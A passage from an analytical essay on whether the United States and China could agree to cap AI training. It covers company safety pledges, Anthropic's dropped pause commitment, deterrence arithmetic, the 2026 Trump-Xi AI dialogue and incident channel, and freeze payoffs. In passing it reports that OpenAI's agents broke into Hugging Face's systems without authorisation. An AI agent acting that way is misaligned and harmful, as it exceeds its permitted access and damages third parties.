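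The deleted article suggests that the reaction changed the official line, but much of that reaction was Chinese. More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned He in a joint statement almost at once. They feared for their patients and for their own standing abroad, so concern about foreign opinion was part of the domestic pressure. Beijing had little to lose by agreeing with them, because edited babies offered it neither military power nor a large industry. The affair is therefore a good precedent for banning a reckless AI experiment that Chinese researchers already dislike, but a poor one for limiting the country's leading AI companies.

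### How AI companies have kept their promises

Companies' pledges to governments are the nearest thing to a direct test for AI. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 were supposed to publish their risk thresholds before the Paris summit the following February. That month, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) reported a watchdog group's complaint that companies had not followed through. More had done so by the end of the year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 16 original signatories and four later ones, and 12 of these 20 companies had published a policy by December 2025. China's Zhipu AI, one of the original signatories, was not among the 12.

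Publishing a policy is the easy part of the pledge. Researchers scored the 12 policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave Anthropic's 34%. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against AI risks, reports that the leading American companies have since published fuller policies, but that these still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

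These scores assess what companies wrote, whereas in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess what companies did. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The team broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one.

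| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also build few models of their own. The low scores therefore don't show that the companies broke their word. The high scores are just as ambiguous, because a company like OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without any request from the White House. The team recommends that future pledges require companies to report what they changed, which would at least make selection easier to detect.

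### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest voluntary commitment to limit scaling in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

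Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited the difficulty of applying its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The company also said that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, but they had not.

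The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals, which the company will grade itself on, and requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the changes. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, without the consent from others that a state needs to amend a treaty.

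Anthropic is only one company, and it changed its policy before reaching the higher levels, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. Still, its choices about which commitments to keep fit the argument about shallow and deep treaties well. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards that the old policy required against chemical and biological misuse, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It gave up the promise to pause, which could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. Admitting outside evaluators, which Amodei promised in September regardless of what rivals did, is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

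The old policy may have affected other developers and governments more than it affected Anthropic's own scaling. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that the idea helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such policies. Governments were pressing companies for safety policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example was probably only one cause. Once a voluntary promise becomes law, it no longer depends on the company that made it, but these laws do not include the promise to pause.

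### When a promise is enough

The penalty rule from the two-country example accounts for most of these cases once it includes losses at home. Let *G* be what a state or company gains by breaking a promise. If others find out, which again has probability *p*, it loses *A* in goodwill abroad and *D* at home, where courts, legislators, scientists or voters may punish it. The promise holds when

*p*(*A* + *D*) > *G*.

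Suppose *A* is 0.4, *D* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9. The expected loss from breaking a promise is then 1.08, just enough to deter a state that would gain 1 by breaking it. The expected loss falls to 0.36 if nobody at home cares, or to 0.6 if the chance of discovery is only 50%. If rivals start to pull ahead and *G* rises to 2, the original loss of 1.08 is no longer enough to deter the state. A formal penalty of 2 would raise the expected loss to 2.88, which would be enough.

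Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect norms to fail when the reward for a harmful action outweighs the disapproval it brings, and they think this is likely with AI. Their claim is too broad, because some AI commitments require states to give up much less than others.

| AI commitment | Gain from breaking it | Chance of discovery | Support at home | Is a promise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Small | Very high | Some, including new laws | Usually |
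| Admit outside evaluators | Small or moderate | High | Some | Perhaps, while they find nothing costly |
| Pause until safeguards are ready | Large if rivals continue | Moderate, since thresholds are vague | Weak | No |
| Train nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP | Very large | High only for large sites | Weak | No |
| Stop research on better algorithms | Large | Low | Weak | No |

A government can change these entries. It can make a vague promise precise, so that others can tell when someone breaks it, or write it into domestic law, so that courts and regulators have to act. It can also make the promise conditional on similar restraint by rivals. *G* is then smaller, because nobody falls behind by keeping the promise. But a single suspected violation may release everyone from it.

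A penalty alone would not be enough for the last row of the table either. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding banned research that was worth 2 to the country doing it, that country's total loss if caught would have to exceed 20 to deter it. Few governments would believe a threat that large, so a penalty would work only if inspectors had a better way to detect the research.

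## Would the United States and China accept limits?

Governments are likely to break a promise to cap AI training unless someone penalises them for it, and nobody can easily penalise the United States or China. Any limit on those two countries therefore has to be one both governments want. By early December 2026, neither had publicly offered to limit its own training, but they had agreed to talk about AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

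### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) calls that meeting a cautious but meaningful step, though no second meeting followed for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should resume talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

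*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the talks resumed in September as part of the trade negotiations. Including AI in those negotiations could make it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on chips or rare earths, but a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. No item limits AI development or mentions chip controls.

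The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both countries' passages on the dialogue, which are nearly identical. The Americans promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The Americans also call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use this name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless for now, but it would complicate a treaty like MIRI's, which aims to prevent superintelligence, if one party used that word for all AI.

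Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Even a clear rule would not have produced an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. A channel between governments works only if companies notice incidents and have to report them to their own governments. The other government must also answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

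It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, said on 10 November that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news service Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, but neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

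Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That would go further than the promise Xi made with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It records Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control and Trump's call for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Outsiders can't tell what China promised unless both governments publish the same commitment.

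The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### What Washington wants

Trump wants the United States to win the AI race. His executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, and his government called its main AI strategy "Winning the Race". That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that restrict AI. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

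In Shenzhen, Trump vowed to block "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him saying more broadly in the same speech that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Taken literally, that would rule out strict American laws as well as a treaty.

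Trump also told the summit that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. His government has acted firmly when it saw a security threat, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The administration seems to object to permanent rules, especially foreign ones, more than to government control of AI. Trump might therefore accept a limit he negotiated personally with Xi and could abandon when he liked. Such a deal would be easier to reach than a treaty but much less reliable.

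Bessent tries to separate safety from competition. According to AsiaOne, he said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with the race. He also said that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, the two governments can cooperate where doing so does not threaten the American lead, which allows an incident channel but leaves little room for a cap on training.

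### What Congress would have to do

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since 1967, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

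A president can avoid needing two-thirds of the Senate by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by majority vote, as Nixon did with the first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. He can also make a promise on his own authority, which is faster but easier to undo. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Even a treaty the Senate has approved may not last. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate.

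To keep a promise to limit AI, the United States would also need power over its own companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would help the United States keep such a promise.

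| Proposal | Most relevant provision | Weakness for an international limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A rule about releases can miss models that companies use only internally |
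| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act would be the most useful of the three proposals for carrying out an agreement with China. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check much of what a foreign government would want to know. None of the proposals is law, and Trump could veto any that passed. Any not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

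A Chinese leader could make a binding promise more easily than an American president could, but would find it harder to prove that he was keeping it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature can ratify a treaty with little risk of defeat, and regulators can impose new rules on companies quickly. However, foreigners would have few independent courts, journalists or opposition politicians to tell them whether China was enforcing its promise.

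### What Beijing wants

Xi has asked for international rules on AI much more readily than Trump. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the same article, Xi again asked the two countries to coordinate, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

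China supports rules on AI but also claims a right to equal treatment. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, claimed an equal right for every country to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. An equal cap on both superpowers could fit these principles, but a cap that left American chip controls in place would be much harder to reconcile with them.

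Xi's economic plans depend heavily on the use of AI. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth", IANS reported. Under a 2025 plan, the government aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 90% of their potential market by 2030. A cap on new training would delay some of this, but Chinese companies could keep expanding the use of models they already had. China might therefore accept a training cap more readily than limits on using AI, though the government has not said so.

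Many in China suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold their country back, as the Foreign Ministry's reaction to Amodei's essay showed. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump had asked for talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American restrictions on Chinese AI, which came with the November rule.

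Other Chinese figures support cooperation, including the former ambassador Cui Tiankai and Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University. Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) argues that dialogue cannot end the rivalry but could help both countries manage shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis. It also notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, have recently spoken in public about human-level AI and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In late September, a Chinese spokesperson said the government was willing to continue exchanges through the official dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

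These statements are good evidence that China would attend more talks but weak evidence that it would stop scaling, because a government can keep AI "under human control", as it understands the phrase, while training ever larger models.

### Who would gain from a freeze?

A country that is behind in a race may welcome a freeze because it stops the leader from pulling further ahead, or reject one because the country would then never catch up, and governments have done both.

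In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. It would give up its bombs only after a system of inspections and controls was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, because until then the United States would have both the weapons and the knowledge while other countries made no progress. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

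In 1922 Japan accepted the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited it to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan could not afford to outbuild them, and it won a promise that they would not strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

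A simple calculation shows how the terms of a freeze affect each side. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country and losing it is worth 0.2, while a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If a country thinks it has a chance *w* of winning, and the race has a chance *d* of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth

(1 − *d*)(0.2 + 0.8*w*).

If both governments put the American chance of winning at 70%, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 0.76 to the United States and 0.44 to China, or 1.2 in total. Suppose a safe freeze is also worth 1.2 in total, and its terms determine each country's share.

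| Terms of the freeze | Worth to the US | Worth to China | Risk at which the US accepts | Risk at which China accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls stay | 0.85 | 0.35 | Any | Above 20% |
| Washington relaxes chip controls | 0.75 | 0.45 | Above 1% | Any |

If the chip controls stay, the freeze preserves the American lead, and China would accept it only if it saw a large risk in continuing. If Washington relaxes them, both countries would accept the freeze even if they saw only a small risk. The exact numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to negotiate a limit on training while refusing to discuss chips. Relaxing the controls could help persuade China to accept a limit, as the promise about Pacific bases helped persuade Japan.

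The kind of limit also affects which country gains. Both countries have more than enough chips to reach MIRI's proposed cap, so the American advantage in computing power would matter much less for training under that cap. Amodei's plan would slow progress but keep the chip controls, so the United States would probably remain ahead. An American president would therefore have more reason to prefer a slower pace, while a Chinese leader would have more reason to prefer a low cap.

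Both governments may also overestimate their chances. Suppose that Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks its own chance is 50%. Without a risk of catastrophe, racing then seems to be worth 0.84 to the United States and 0.6 to China, a total of 1.44. A freeze worth 1.2 cannot satisfy both unless

(1 − *d*) × 1.44 < 1.2,

which requires a risk above about 17%. When the two governments agreed about their chances, any risk was enough if the terms were right.

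Both sides show some signs of this optimism. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry, while the Chinese commentators in July thought Washington feared losing its lead. Both could be right, since one claim is about chips and the other about AI as a whole. But a Chinese leader who expects to catch up soon and an American president who expects to stay ahead will both think they can do better by waiting.

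### Is shared fear enough?

Neither government has published an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In the example, a 5% risk would be enough for a freeze if both countries agreed about their chances of winning and Washington relaxed its chip controls, but not if the controls stayed or each country thought it was likely to win. The survey is three years old, and politicians may not share the researchers' view.

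American voters seem more willing than their president to slow AI development. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. The question was about rules in general, so the result does not show that voters would support a treaty with China. In China, public fear is unlikely to push the government towards a limit. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents there thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

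The two governments may also fear different things. Bessent worries about Chinese models attacking American computers. Xi's phrase about human control may refer to censorship as much as to AI that escapes from its developers. A government that trusts its own companies and fears its rival's models has a reason to race. Fear gives a government a reason to accept limits only if it thinks its own systems might get out of control.

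The Cold War is a mixed precedent. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the ban still allowed underground tests, and the Soviet arsenal grew about tenfold by the mid-1980s. The first limits on the number of missiles came in 1972, nine years after the hotline. If the incident channel leads to limits on AI at the same pace, they will arrive around 2035, which is too late if forecasts of automated AI research by 2028 are correct.

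A serious accident could lead the United States and China to accept limits sooner, but it might also make each government blame the other. They would be more likely to respond well if they had already agreed how to investigate incidents. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw both a shared risk and a looming competition between the two countries.

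### What would show that they are moving

Some steps would reveal more about the two governments' intentions than others, because they would cost more.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Agree which incidents require a warning | No public threshold | Both governments recognise some of the same dangers |
| Publish the same text on military AI | Bessent has described an agreement that the Chinese account leaves out | The two sides have made the same promise |
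| Test models together | Experts have suggested it | Each side will reveal some of what its models can do |
| Warn each other before large training runs | MIRI has proposed it | Each side will reveal some of its plans |
| Discuss chip controls in the AI talks | Washington has just tightened them | The United States may pay for Chinese restraint |
| Pass a law that lets Washington limit training | Three proposals, none of them law | The United States could keep a promise |

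Incident thresholds are the easiest to agree on. The two governments could start with a narrow rule, such as a warning within 24 hours whenever an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers without its operator's permission. The Hugging Face attack would have required such a warning. A government that had no intention of limiting AI could still accept this rule, so agreement on it would provide little evidence about whether a cap was possible.

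A promise to announce large training runs would be more informative. Each government would have to know what its own companies were planning, and its rival would get some idea of their progress. Inspectors could also check the announcements later.

Talks about chips would be the strongest sign that the United States and China might accept limits. The two countries have already eased some of their controls on chips and rare earths to reduce tension, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Washington could ease its controls further in return for limits on training. The November rule tightened controls instead, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought such restrictions could strain the improved relations.

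Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that they still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce at that meeting. Because the AI talks began within the trade negotiations, the meeting will also show whether either government is ready to include chips and AI safety in the same deal.
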